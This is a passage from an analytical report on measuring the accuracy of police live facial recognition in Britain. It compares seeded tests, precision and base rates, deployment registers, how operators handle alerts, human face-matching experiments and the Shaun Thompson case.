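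| Instructions to walkers | Walk normally, no looking down at phones | No description |
| Faces the software never logged | Checked against the log of walks | No description |

The length of the watchlist doesn't explain the difference between the results. A longer list gives the software more chances to rank the wrong person above the right one, so the laboratory's list of 180,000 should have made its test slightly harder. The threshold was also 55 in both tests, but a score of 55 may not have meant the same thing if the vans ran a different version of the software.

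The best-documented explanation for the gap is the environment. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force's account of the two studies, reports that both found that environmental conditions affected how well the software identified people. One test took place in summer sun and the other in winter, when the light is weaker and people wear hoods, hats and scarves. But the force doesn't say how large the effect was in Chelmsford. Results on the laboratory's five dates differed by nine points at most, so weather would need to have had a much larger effect in February to explain the whole gap.

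The Cambridge researchers also studied occlusion, meaning anything that blocks the camera's view of a face. Jennings lists it among their research questions, but only as a possible cause of differences between demographic groups. Blocked faces may well have lowered the overall TPIR too.

The remaining explanations are conjecture. Older or poorer reference photographs would lower TPIR, as would actors looking at their phones. The vans also had to process video live, whereas the laboratory processed recordings offline, and an overloaded live system can skip frames. All of these explanations are plausible, and the researchers could check them against their own records.

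How the evaluators treated undetected faces could matter most. Suppose an actor walks past ten times, the camera gets a usable view of the face on six of those walks, and the software recognises it on five. TPIR is 50% if the evaluator counts every walk, but 83% if the evaluator counts only the six on which the software processed a face. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the two studies, even though the software is the same.

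The laboratory's report isn't entirely clear about whether an undetected face counts as a miss. It divides each person's matches by that person's recognition opportunities, which suggests that it does. But a footnote about people who hide their faces from the camera states that the report's focus was on faces the system processed. If undetected faces did count as misses, there can't have been many, since the software found people on 95.4% of walks at a threshold of 40. In that case, the recruits' faces must have been unusually easy to capture.

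Two other pieces of evidence suggest that genuine matches score lower on the Essex vans than they did on the laboratory's footage. The first is the Southend replay, in which lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 appeared to double the number of correct matches. On the laboratory's footage, the same change added only about one correct match for every 15 already found. Southend was a single deployment with unconfirmed identities, but the contrast is large.

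The other is how rare false alerts were in Essex. Jennings counts four in 2,586,230 faces scanned. At the laboratory's rate, scaled to a watchlist of 2,000, there would have been about 49. If all scores on the vans are lower than in the laboratory, both false and correct alerts would be rarer than the laboratory's results imply. But false alerts could be rare for other reasons. For example, the laboratory's watchlist had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, and Essex's probably doesn't. The Cambridge test also produced six false identifications. These would count against the explanation that scores are lower on the vans if the threshold was 55, but the press reports don't give it.

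Corsight or the researchers could find the cause by comparing the scores of genuine matches in the two tests. If the Chelmsford scores are generally lower, the cause is the images, the photographs or the software version. If the scores are similar but many walks have no score, the cameras failed to capture the faces.

### What Essex Police did with the two results

The county's data ethics committee recommended something close to this. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), members advised the force in November 2025 not to ignore either study, and suggested that it bring the laboratory and the Cambridge team together to work out why their results differed. In its 2026 account, the force says that it used the findings of both studies and favoured neither. The steps it lists in response don't include a joint explanation of the difference. The force concludes that both studies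 showed the algorithm performing "at a high level", but doesn't mention that in one of them the system missed about half the people it was looking for.

The two studies also led to different advice about the threshold. Cambridge advised that Essex could safely lower it. The force then consulted Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, who relied on the laboratory's analysis. He advised against raising the threshold above 55, because the system would miss more offenders, and against lowering it below 50 without exceptional need. He said the force could go down to 51, but that a 1.7% gain in identifications was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms. Essex kept the threshold at 55.

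Those two percentages are shares of different totals, and the 0.23% fits the laboratory's results only for the watchlist of 180,000, about 90 times as long as an Essex list. An average Essex deployment scans about 34,000 faces and produces about five correct alerts. At the laboratory's rates, with a watchlist of 2,000, a threshold of 51 would find roughly one more wanted person and add about ten false alerts every 11 deployments. So Taylor's caution looks reasonable if those rates hold for the vans. If genuine matches on the vans do score low, a lower threshold would find many more people than this, and Cambridge's advice would look better.

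For someone planning a deployment in Essex in early 2025, 50.7% was the more relevant figure, because it came from the force's own vans. The laboratory's 89% is better evidence of what the software can do with fresh photographs, good light and cooperative walkers. Neither figure necessarily describes the system in use now. Corsight has told the force that it changed the algorithm to reduce the differences between groups. Essex has also changed two settings since August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days:

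- The system now ignores a live face until it reaches 60 pixels, up from 50. This should improve the quality of each comparison, but the software gets less time to recognise someone who is walking past, and it may never process a face that stays far from the camera.
- The system now rejects any watchlist photograph in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. TPIR counts only people on the watchlist, so removing the worst photographs can raise it even though the police are now looking for fewer people.

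A new seeded test would measure the combined effect of these changes. The regular check that Jennings describes is a quarterly review of alerts, stops and outcomes. Like any other deployment record, it does not include the wanted people who passed the cameras without triggering an alert.

### Earlier field tests

Seeded tests of live facial recognition are more than 20 years old. Police in Tampa, Florida, scanned the crowd at the Super Bowl in January 2001 and installed a system in the Ybor City nightlife district that summer. They dropped it in 2003, having made no arrests with it. As with the London rail trial, no one could tell from that record alone whether the software had missed wanted people or none had walked past.

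In 2002, two American airports tested facial recognition by using their own employees as the wanted people. At Palm Beach International Airport, the system recognised 15 volunteers on 455 of 958 passes, or 47%. Glasses and turned heads made recognition less reliable. At Logan Airport in Boston, volunteers passed the cameras 249 times and the systems caught them 153 times, or 61%. Both tests were small, but they gave the airports an estimate of how often the systems recognised a wanted person, which Tampa still lacked after two years of operation.

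Orlando ran two pilots of Amazon's Rekognition software between 2017 and 2019, with police officers volunteering as the people to find. The city gave up without getting a result, after failing to get a reliable video feed from its cameras to the software. A supplier's accuracy figure doesn't cover this kind of failure, which a short technical rehearsal would expose.

British forces ran many more live deployments in that period. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* counts 10 trials by the Met between 2016 and 2019 and 69 by South Wales Police between 2017 and 2020. Cardiff University's evaluation of the South Wales work, published in 2018, included its own seeded test. The researchers found that poor light and low-quality watchlist photographs made recognition worse, and that the system could lag or crash when large crowds filled the picture.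 South Wales Police also switched to a newer algorithm partway through, and its results improved, so pooled figures for the whole period would not have described either version.

The Met published its own evaluation with the National Physical Laboratory in 2020. At some of the trials, police staff played the wanted people by walking through the crowds, with their photographs on a separate watchlist. The system found about 70% of them and raised roughly one false alert for every 1,000 people who passed.

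The results rose from 47% to 61%, 70% and 89% over two decades. The software improved enormously in that time, but the tests also differed in their cameras, photographs, thresholds and volunteers, so the rise can't be attributed to software alone. Nor did every result follow the rise. In 2025, police cameras on a street in Chelmsford, England, found about the same share of known people as the system at Palm Beach, even though their software was far better than anything available in 2002.

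## Working out what share of alerts are right

An officer who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right. This probability, called precision, depends on TPIR, FPIR and how many wanted people are in the crowd, so a force can't get it from a test report.

### The formula and a worked example

Let *p* be the base rate. If *n* people walk past, *n* × *p* of them are on the watchlist, and the system correctly flags a share TPIR of those. The other *n* × (1 − *p*) people are not on it, and the system wrongly flags a share FPIR of them. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and *n* cancels out:

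precision = *p* × TPIR / (*p* × TPIR + (1 − *p*) × FPIR).

The National Physical Laboratory's results for Corsight's software at a threshold of 55 were a TPIR of 89% and a projected FPIR of 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000. Suppose 100,000 people pass the camera and 200 of them are on the watchlist. At these rates, the system correctly flags 0.89 × 200 = 178 people and wrongly flags 99,800 / 5,700, or about 17.5. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, is therefore 178 / 195.5, or 91%.

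The first column of results below repeats the calculation for crowds with fewer wanted people. The second uses the TPIR of 50.7% from the Cambridge test in Chelmsford. The third uses a TPIR of 89% again but cuts the watchlist to 1,800, which lowers the projected FPIR to 1 in 57,000.

| People on the watchlist, out of 100,000 | TPIR 89%, list of 18,000 | TPIR 50.7%, list of 18,000 | TPIR 89%, list of 1,800 |
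|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 91% | 85% | 99% |
| 20 | 50% | 37% | 91% |
| 2 | 9% | 5% | 50% |

The software and its settings stay the same down the first column. It produces 17 or 18 false alerts every time, but fewer and fewer correct ones. Half of all alerts are wrong once the base rate falls to about FPIR / TPIR, which here is one passer-by in 5,000.

The second column shows that precision is a poor guide to misses. With 200 wanted people in the crowd, the weaker system finds 101 of them and the stronger one finds 178, yet the weaker system's precision is only six points lower. A force that publishes only its precision could be missing half the people it is looking for.

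The third column makes short watchlists look better than they usually are, because it assumes that the shorter list still has as many people in the crowd. If a force cut its list from 18,000 to 1,800 at random, only about 20 of the original 200 would still be on it. Precision would be 91% both before and after. To see why, let *a* be the average share of passers-by accounted for by each person on the list, and *f* the false match rate for a single comparison. With *N* people on the list and one photograph of each, *p* = *N* × *a* and FPIR ≈ *N* × *f*. When *p* is small,

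correct alerts / false alerts ≈ (*N* × *a* × TPIR) / (*N* × *f*) = *a* × TPIR / *f*.

The length of the list cancels out of the calculation, so a shorter list improves precision only if the police remove the people least likely to walk past, such as suspects who live at the other end of the country.

### Two error rates from one trial

The best-known argument about the accuracy of live facial recognition was over whether to divide the number of errors by the number of matches or by the number of faces scanned. Researchers from the University of Essex observed six of the Met's ten early trials. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that only eight of the system's 42 matches were correct, an error rate of 81%. The Met preferred to divide by every face the system had processed, which gave an error rate of 0.1%. Its deputy assistant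 commissioner, Duncan Ball, said the force was "extremely disappointed" with the report's "negative and unbalanced tone".

The two sides could have agreed on everything that happened. If the Met was counting the same 34 wrong matches, its 0.1% figure implies that the cameras processed roughly 34,000 faces.

The 81% figure is relevant to someone officers have just stopped, and to a commander deciding how much an alert justifies. A person who isn't on the watchlist can use the 0.1% figure to judge their risk of setting off a false alert by walking down that street, and a planner can use it to estimate how many false alerts to expect from a crowd of a given size.

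The 81% figure is based on only 42 alerts, so the 95% confidence interval for the share that were wrong runs from about 67% to 90%. The figure is also specific to those streets and watchlists, since the same software would have produced a different one with a different base rate.

A worse problem with the 0.1% figure is that, like the 99.9997% figure for Essex, it makes any system that rarely raises an alert look good. A system that picked 34 innocent people at random out of 34,000 would also have an error rate of 0.1%. The Met's system was far better than chance, but the error rate per face doesn't show this. Even if one passer-by in 500 had been on the watchlist, 42 random alerts would have picked out an average of 0.08 of them, and the Met's system found eight.

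Precision isn't one of the three key metrics in the College of Policing's guidance. The Met's trials had a false positive rate of about 0.1%, which the College later set as its limit, yet four in five of their matches were wrong. Essex Police now tells the public that accuracy "cannot be explained by a single figure" and gives both TPIR and FPIR. That is an improvement, but readers can't calculate precision from those two rates without the base rate.

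The same argument has since arisen in Australia. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reports that a five-month police trial in Western Australia, which ended in October 2026, produced nine incorrect alerts among 1,380,882 faces. The police put the error rate at 0.00065%, but the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated it. The trial also led to 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If each of those came from a separate correct alert, and there were no other correct alerts, about 3% of alerts were wrong, which is still a good result but nearly 5,000 times the police figure.

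The denominator can also become unclear when one force quotes another. British Transport Police tells passengers that in the Met's experience "approximately 1 in 230,000 recognitions" are incorrect. Most readers would take a recognition to be a match. The Met's register has fewer than 3,000 alerts for the first nine and a half months of 2026, so the 230,000 can only be faces scanned. The Met reported that its commissioner, Mark Rowley, cited a similar ratio of 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year.

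### From Cardiff in 2017 to London in 2026

The worst published result from a British deployment is one of the earliest. South Wales Police used NEC's NeoFace software at the Champions League final in Cardiff on 3 June 2017, when 170,000 football fans were in the city. The system raised 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong and 173 were right. *Facial recognition proves 'more than a match'* (Hudson, 2018) took these figures from the force's website, along with counts for other events over the following months.

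| Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, June 2017 | 173 | 2,297 | 7% |
| Anthony Joshua v Carlos Takam, boxing | 5 | 46 | 10% |
| Four autumn rugby internationals | 15 | 71 | 17% |
| Elvis Festival, Porthcawl | 10 | 7 | 59% |
| Liam Gallagher concert, December 2017 | 6 | 0 | 100% |

The final dominates the table's totals. Precision was 7.9% across all five rows, and 23% without the final. South Wales Police blamed the low precision that day on poor-quality photographs supplied by agencies including UEFA and Interpol, and on its own inexperience, as this was its first major deployment. It added that operators disregarded most false matches and that nobody had been arrested after one.

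Current results are very different. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from live deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Met counted ten false alerts from more than three million faces over the same period, which the Met expressed as a rate of 0.0003% of faces scanned. Precision must also have been high. If every arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were wrong.

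Such bounds are unnecessary for 2026, because the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment. Its rows up to 16 October total 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces and 2,878 alerts, 17 of them false. False alerts made up 0.6% of all alerts, and there was about one for every 270,000 faces.

The register also shows what to check before relying on a total like this:

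- It classes about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of them were wrong, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%.
- The column for unconfirmed false alerts contains a zero for every deployment. An evaluator should ask how the Met records an alert that an operator rejects on screen.
- A few rows don't add up. The one for Bromley on 29 September has seven alerts, none of them marked either true or false.
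- For Uxbridge on 1 October it gives a false alert rate of 0.00008%. One false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%, so somebody forgot to convert the fraction into a percentage.
- The number of faces is an estimate. For Wood Green High Road it is 31,360 on 18 March and 4,324 on 16 September, although the two deployments lasted about as long as each other. The street may have been quieter or the cameras may have covered less of it, but the rate per face depends heavily on this number. Precision doesn't use it at all.

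None of these problems is large enough to change the overall picture. The Met's alerts are now nearly always right.

The College's limit had little to do with that result. At the limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces, the Met would have had about 4,650 false alerts from those crowds instead of 17. With 2,861 correct alerts, precision would have been 38%.

Base rates vary widely between places. In Brixton on 17 July, the Met scanned 28,555 faces and got 25 alerts. At Leicester Square on 6 August, it scanned 28,189 faces with a watchlist of nearly the same length and got one alert. All 26 alerts were correct. At the Met's average false alert rate, either crowd should produce about 0.1 false alerts. The expected precision is 99.6% for a crowd like Brixton's and about 91% for one like Leicester Square's, though one alert is too few to estimate Leicester Square's usual base rate reliably.

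The alert rate at the same site can also vary from day to day. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows one alert per 3,100 faces in Manchester city centre on 29 December and one per 900 a week later.

### What may explain the improvement

At the Cardiff final there were 13 false alerts for every correct one. In London in 2026 there was one false alert for every 168 correct ones, so the ratio of correct to false alerts was about 2,200 times higher.

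Having more wanted people in the crowd can't explain much of the rise in the share of correct alerts. If each of the 170,000 fans in Cardiff passed a camera once, the system raised a correct alert for about one person in 980. The Met's rate in 2026 was one in 1,600, so correct alerts were if anything more common in 2017. The large change was in false alerts, which fell from about one person in 74 to one in 270,000. The length of the watchlist can't explain that fall either. False alerts grow roughly in proportion to the list, so Cardiff's list would have needed to be thousands of times as long as the Met's 18,000, with tens of millions of photographs.

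That leaves the software, the threshold, the photographs and the siting of the cameras.

In late 2017, South Wales Police adopted the newer algorithm, NEC's M20. Biometric Update reported that Cardiff University's evaluation found at most 26% of matches were then confirmed as correct, and half of the live matches were confirmed as false. This was much better than 7%, but far below the Met's current figures. NEC has kept improving the software, and British Transport Police now uses a version called M40, which the National Physical Laboratory tested for the Met and South Wales Police.

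The threshold alone could explain much of the difference in precision. The Met used 0.64 for every deployment in its 2026 register. In the laboratory's test of Corsight's software, which shows the effect of the threshold most clearly, each increase of 3.5 points roughly halved the false alerts. For the earlier crowd of 100,000, with 200 wanted people in it and a watchlist of 18,000, precision would be about 40% at a threshold of 40 and 97% at 60. The higher threshold would also miss 17 more wanted people, but anyone who saw only the alerts might think the force had bought better software.

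Better photographs would also help. South Wales Police blamed the pictures it received from other agencies in 2017. British Transport Police now uses only custody images it holds itself.

The effect of location is harder to judge. Cardiff University found that the 2017 system struggled with large crowds and with people who wore glasses or hats or moved quickly. The Met mostly deploys on high streets, where it has more control over where people walk than a force does outside a stadium. But crowds alone no longer ruin the results. On the two days of the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, the Met ran eight deployments, scanned about 293,000 faces and got 221 alerts, only one of which was false.

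Police records don't show how much each of these four causes contributed, because the forces changed several things at once and logged only the combined result. To measure each effect, someone would have to run the same footage repeatedly, changing one thing each time. The National Physical Laboratory has done this to compare NEC's and Corsight's software, but nobody appears to have done it with an algorithm from 2017. The improvement is therefore good evidence that today's whole arrangement works better than the one in Cardiff, but weak evidence of how much the supplier's software contributed. A force that buys the current software but sets a low threshold and loads poor photographs shouldn't expect the Met's precision.

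### Railway stations and a ferry port

British Transport Police began a pilot at London railway stations on 11 February 2026, using NeoFace at a threshold of 0.64, the same setting as the Met. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that by June the pilot had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones. The group considered the results poor and the implications for people's rights troubling.

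The same counts can produce both of the earlier headlines. Every alert in the stations was wrong, so precision was 0%. But the false alert rate, one in 330,000 faces, was slightly lower than the Met's rate on the streets. The difference was that the stations had no correct alerts, while the Met's rate would have produced about 200.

The watchlist is a likely reason. During the pilot it covered only people of interest to British Transport Police, and the force focused on serious offences. Someone wanted only by the Met could walk through Euston without triggering an alert, but might well have triggered one outside. The force says that adding people wanted elsewhere would depend on national policy. It had tried another way to raise the base rate, choosing stations where its data suggested that serious offenders were likely to pass.

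The cameras could also be at fault. Vans don't fit inside stations, so the force mounted movable cameras on the concourses, and a poor view of people's faces would lower TPIR. A seeded test on a station concourse would show which explanation is right, but scanning more people won't. In August the force extended the trial to November and added Underground stations. It has promised a full assessment at the end.

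A count of zero needs careful interpretation, whether the event is an error or a correct alert. If the true rate of an event is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so a force that has seen no errors in *n* trials can be reasonably confident only that the error rate is below 3/*n*. Applying this "rule of three" to the stations puts their rate of correct alerts below one in 110,000 faces, at least 60 times lower than the Met's, so bad luck does not explain the shortage of correct alerts.

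The rule of three gives a looser limit for small pilots that report no false alerts. In November 2025, the Home Office tested live recognition for immigration enforcement at the port of Holyhead in Wales. Over eight deployments, the system scanned about 7,500 faces against watchlists of up to 4,868, again at a threshold of 0.64. It led to two interventions and one arrest, with no false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition*. The pilot is good evidence that the system met the Home Office's target of no more than 0.1% false alerts, since a rate of exactly 0.1% would have produced about seven or eight. But the rule allows a true rate as high as one in 2,500, which is more than 100 times the Met's. The precision is even less certain. If the two interventions came from two correct alerts, a system whose alerts were right only a quarter of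 the time would still get two out of two about once in 16 attempts.

Sussex Police has a stronger record. Biometric Update reported that the force called its system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts from 180,000 faces, all correct. By the same rule, up to 5% of its alerts could still be wrong in the long run, and the claim doesn't account for anyone the cameras missed. To show that fewer than 1% of alerts are wrong, a force needs about 300 consecutive correct alerts. The Met generates that many alerts in about a month. At Holyhead's pace of two interventions every eight deployments, reaching 300 would take 1,200 deployments.

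## Measuring what officers do with an alert

An alert affects a passer-by only if an officer acts on it. Two forces with equally accurate software can therefore stop very different numbers of innocent people, depending on how many wrong matches their operators catch. The fullest record of how operators perform comes from London in 2018 and 2019, when the Met let an outside researcher sit beside its operators.

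### Six deployments seen from the control room

Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) covers the last six of the Met's ten early trials. Fussey, a sociologist, observed all six in full, mostly from the control room. He also attended the briefings and debriefings and talked to the officers making the stops. Murray led the legal analysis. The Met never refused their requests to speak to someone.

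The two researchers compared their notes with those of the Met's technical evaluators so that both reports would use the same counts. For Soho and Romford, they also published the time, similarity score, decision and outcome of every alert, so readers can check the totals.

The system raised 46 alerts at a threshold of 0.55, the setting the supplier recommended. Fussey and Murray excluded three that came before the street teams were in place, and one that was a repeat match of somebody officers had already stopped that day. This is what happened to the other 42:

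| Deployment | Eligible alerts | Rejected | Accepted, person lost | Stopped, match wrong | Stopped, match right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
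| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers judged 26 matches credible. They lost four of those people, usually in a crowd, and stopped the other 22. The system had identified eight of the 22 correctly. Nobody checked the identities of the four people officers lost or the 16 whose matches they rejected, so more than eight alerts may have been correct.

A correct match did not always lead to a useful stop. One of the eight people correctly matched was no longer wanted, because the watchlist was out of date, and officers took no action. Another said the courts had already dealt with the listed offence, and officers arrested them over a lesser one. A person whom the system wrongly matched in Soho was wanted for something else. The records list eight arrests after alerts, but the people arrested were not the same eight who were correctly matched.

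### How much the operators' checks helped

If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the system gave operators 8 correct matches and 30 wrong ones, not counting the four people officers lost track of. Operators accepted all 8 correct matches and 14 (47%) of the wrong ones, so their review raised precision from 21% (8 of 38) to 36% (8 of 22). With only 30 wrong matches, the 95% confidence interval for the share accepted runs from about 30% to 64%.

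A simple formula describes the effect of any human check. Let *k* be the share of right alerts that operators accept, and *w* the share of wrong alerts they accept. Then

right / wrong after adjudication = (*k* / *w*) × right / wrong before adjudication.

In London, *k* / *w* was at most 1 / 0.47, or about 2.1, so the operators at best roughly doubled the ratio of right to wrong matches. That figure assumes all 16 matches they rejected were wrong. If about six of the 16 were right, the rejected matches were right as often as the accepted ones, and the operators' review did not improve the ratio.

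Some of the rejections were surely correct. Operators noted that the faces were of different sexes in two cases and of different ethnicities in another. But they made at least one mistake. On the last afternoon in Romford, operators in the van rejected a correct match, but officers in the street stopped the person anyway. (Fussey and Murray count the final decision, so they include this case in the eight, not the 16.) In Soho, an officer left the van to stop someone while his colleagues were concluding that the age difference probably ruled out a match. That match was also correct. If everyone had waited for the van's decision, the police might have missed two of the eight.

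A higher threshold would have worked better than the operators did. The published scores cover 37 eligible alerts in Soho and Romford:

| | Operators' decisions, threshold 0.55 | Every alert scoring 0.61 or more, no operator |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts accepted | 21 | 7 |
| Confirmed right | 8 | 6 |
| Confirmed wrong | 9 | 0 |
| Never checked | 4 | 1 |

The higher threshold would have prevented all nine mistaken stops, but also two correct ones. A threshold chosen after seeing the results usually performs worse on new data, and 37 alerts is a small sample. Still, any evaluation of what operators contribute should compare their decisions with the effect of changing the threshold, which is easy to do.

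### Why an alert usually led to a stop

Operators accepted the first seven eligible matches, one of which was correct. They first rejected a match midway through the third deployment, when the system matched a passer-by to a much older woman on the watchlist. From then on, they rejected 16 of 35 matches.

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", and one of its several causes was a lack of time. In Stratford, officers stood beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a matched person reached them within seconds. Standing further back would have given the operators longer to decide, but it would have made it easier to lose people in the crowd.

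To save time, operators sometimes radioed a person's description to officers on the street while still deciding whether the match was correct. Officers tried to stop the person every time, even when the operators went on to reject the match. The van team also had no neutral way to settle disagreements. On the final day in Romford, it adopted a rule that officers should stop the person if the team was split.

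Handheld devices added to the problem. In Romford, street officers carried phones that received each alert at the same moment as the team in the van. The Met intended the phones partly as a second check, but they also displayed possible matches that scored below 0.55. Street officers never rejected a match that the van team had accepted, and they often overruled the team when it decided against a stop, so the second check could only add stops. Street officers made the decisive choice at least five times on the final day and were right twice.

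One of the three people the police wrongly stopped was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. Fussey, who was watching from close by, saw that he was distressed. The operators in the van later rejected the match.

Equipment failures also left officers less time to think. When the radio and tablets failed in Soho, an officer set off on foot after a man the system had matched to the watchlist. Comparing the two pictures later showed that the watchlist face had moles and the man's did not, and that their eyes were different colours.

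Boredom may also affect how officers respond to an alert. The second Stratford deployment produced one alert in ten hours. The mood in the control room went from tedium to excitement, and officers pursued the match, which was wrong. One case proves little, but Fussey and Murray suggest measuring whether long quiet periods make operators more willing to accept a match. The 2026 pilot at London railway stations, which produced one alert in about four months, would be a good place to test this.

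Officers heard at every briefing that an alert was not enough to establish someone's identity, but at one of the Stratford briefings they also heard that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

### How discretion and software shape each other

In *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, Fussey, Davies and Innes combine the London observations with Cardiff University's evaluation in South Wales. They argue that "assisted" describes the technology better than "automated" because officers choose the watchlist, the threshold, the camera positions and the response to each alert. The software also changes how officers form suspicions. An officer on patrol usually becomes suspicious after noticing something, whereas with live recognition the suspicion starts with a police record and a possible match from the software.

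Observers saw police both defer to the software and resist it. Trainers in South Wales told operators to ignore the similarity scores and look at the faces. Operators often read the scores aloud anyway, and in several London cases a high score helped persuade officers to stop someone. But one South Wales operator came to distrust the alerts after his van had produced few correct ones while colleagues elsewhere were making arrests.

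The two forces also differed in how often they accepted a match. Operators in South Wales judged 3% of 2,632 alerts credible over the four days around the 2017 Champions League final, and 30% of 268 alerts at later events. In London the figure was 62%. Both forces used NEC's software at similar thresholds, between 0.55 and 0.59. Some of the gap must reflect the quality of the alerts, since poor photographs produced a large number of obvious errors in Cardiff. Local custom also played a part, as disagreements among operators always led to an attempted stop in London but not always in South Wales.

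Fussey and colleagues also note that raising the threshold leaves more of the decision to the software, because operators see fewer doubtful matches. Still, the Soho and Romford scores suggest that innocent passers-by would have been better off with a higher threshold.

Observers can see how a force really works, including habits that aren't in any written procedure, but they can't tell what an operator would have decided without the score or the alert.

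### The Met's objections

The Met saw a draft of Fussey and Murray's report and declined its right of reply. After publication, Duncan Ball made the Met's objections, apart from those about error rates, in a statement that appears in The Register's *Metropolitan Police's facial recognition tech not only crap*. He said the Met had a legal basis for the pilot and had taken legal advice throughout, whereas the researchers thought a court might well find the trials unlawful. He also said that the Met's approach had developed during the pilot, that the deployments had identified wanted offenders, and that the public would expect the police to try new methods.

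None of this contradicts the number of wrong stops or the account of how they came about. Ball was right that the approach had developed. Operators rejected more matches in the later deployments, and the Met paid more attention to where officers stood. But the last deployment, when the team had the most experience, produced the most wrong stops.

### Experiments on people checking faces

In a laboratory the experimenter knows the right answer for every pair of faces, so nobody has to guess about the matches people rejected.

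In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) copied the task of Australian passport staff looking for fraud. Participants saw an applicant's photograph above the eight most similar faces that commercial software had found in a database of more than a million. They had to pick out the applicant's earlier photograph, or answer that it wasn't there. It was among the eight in half the trials. The 36 students in the first experiment were right on 45% of trials with adult faces and 39% with children's, below the 50% they would have scored by answering "not there" every time.

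In a second experiment, 24 passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist facial examiners scored about 20 percentage points higher than both groups. Practice alone seems to help little, and selection and intensive training may help a lot, though seven people is a small sample. The task was also harder than judging a live alert, because participants saw eight candidates instead of one and the adults' photographs were taken nearly ten years apart on average.

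An officer responding to an alert compares a photograph with a person. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested that skill in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* and found that passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else. Some officers were very accurate, but length of experience didn't predict which ones. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reports that error rates of 10% to 20% are common even among professionals in ideal conditions, and that they rise with poor images, old photographs and time pressure.

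Those figures describe people's skill at comparing faces, but a computer's suggestion adds a bias. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Some volunteers saw a label stating that a computer or a human had already judged the pair to be the same person or different people. The experimenters labeled each pair "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the rest.

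The labels moved ratings by a full point on the scale. The effect was the same whether the supposed source was a computer or a human, even though volunteers trusted humans less. The labels changed how much similarity people required before calling two faces a match, but not their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching pairs. In live recognition, every alert is in effect labelled "same person", so the bias always pushes towards a stop.

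Telling people to ignore the software doesn't solve this. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people followed the labels from invented software even when told to ignore them. The software was right on 60% of trials, wrong on 20% and gave no answer on the rest. In the paper's own experiment, people relied on the software more when they were hurried, as operators in a van usually are.

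Irrelevant details about a suspect have a similar effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared a criminal's face with three candidates, all of them innocent. The experimenters randomly assigned similarity ratings to the candidates in one task and criminal histories in the other. Participants thought the candidate with the high rating or the relevant history looked more like the criminal. In the first task, 74% identified an innocent person as the criminal, and in the second, 57% did. Some officers in the British trials also considered the listed offence when deciding whether two faces matched.

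As facial recognition software improves, its remaining errors may be harder for people to catch. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* (2026) cites work suggesting that newer algorithms return wrong candidates who look more plausible.

### Shaun Thompson's stop and the High Court

*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), describes a case that shows how hard such an error can be. On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to protect young people from violence, walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge. The system matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail. The brother was accused of causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson.

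The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after checking his brother's record and seeing a picture of his passport on his phone. Confusing two brothers is an understandable software error, but evaluators should count it as a failure that the officers went ahead with the stop despite their doubts.

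Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court in May 2024. The Met replaced its policy that September. Thompson and Carlo then dropped their challenge to the old policy under an agreement that included a payment to Thompson, so the court never decided whether using the technology on him was lawful. They went on to challenge the new policy, arguing that it gave officers too much freedom over where to use live recognition.

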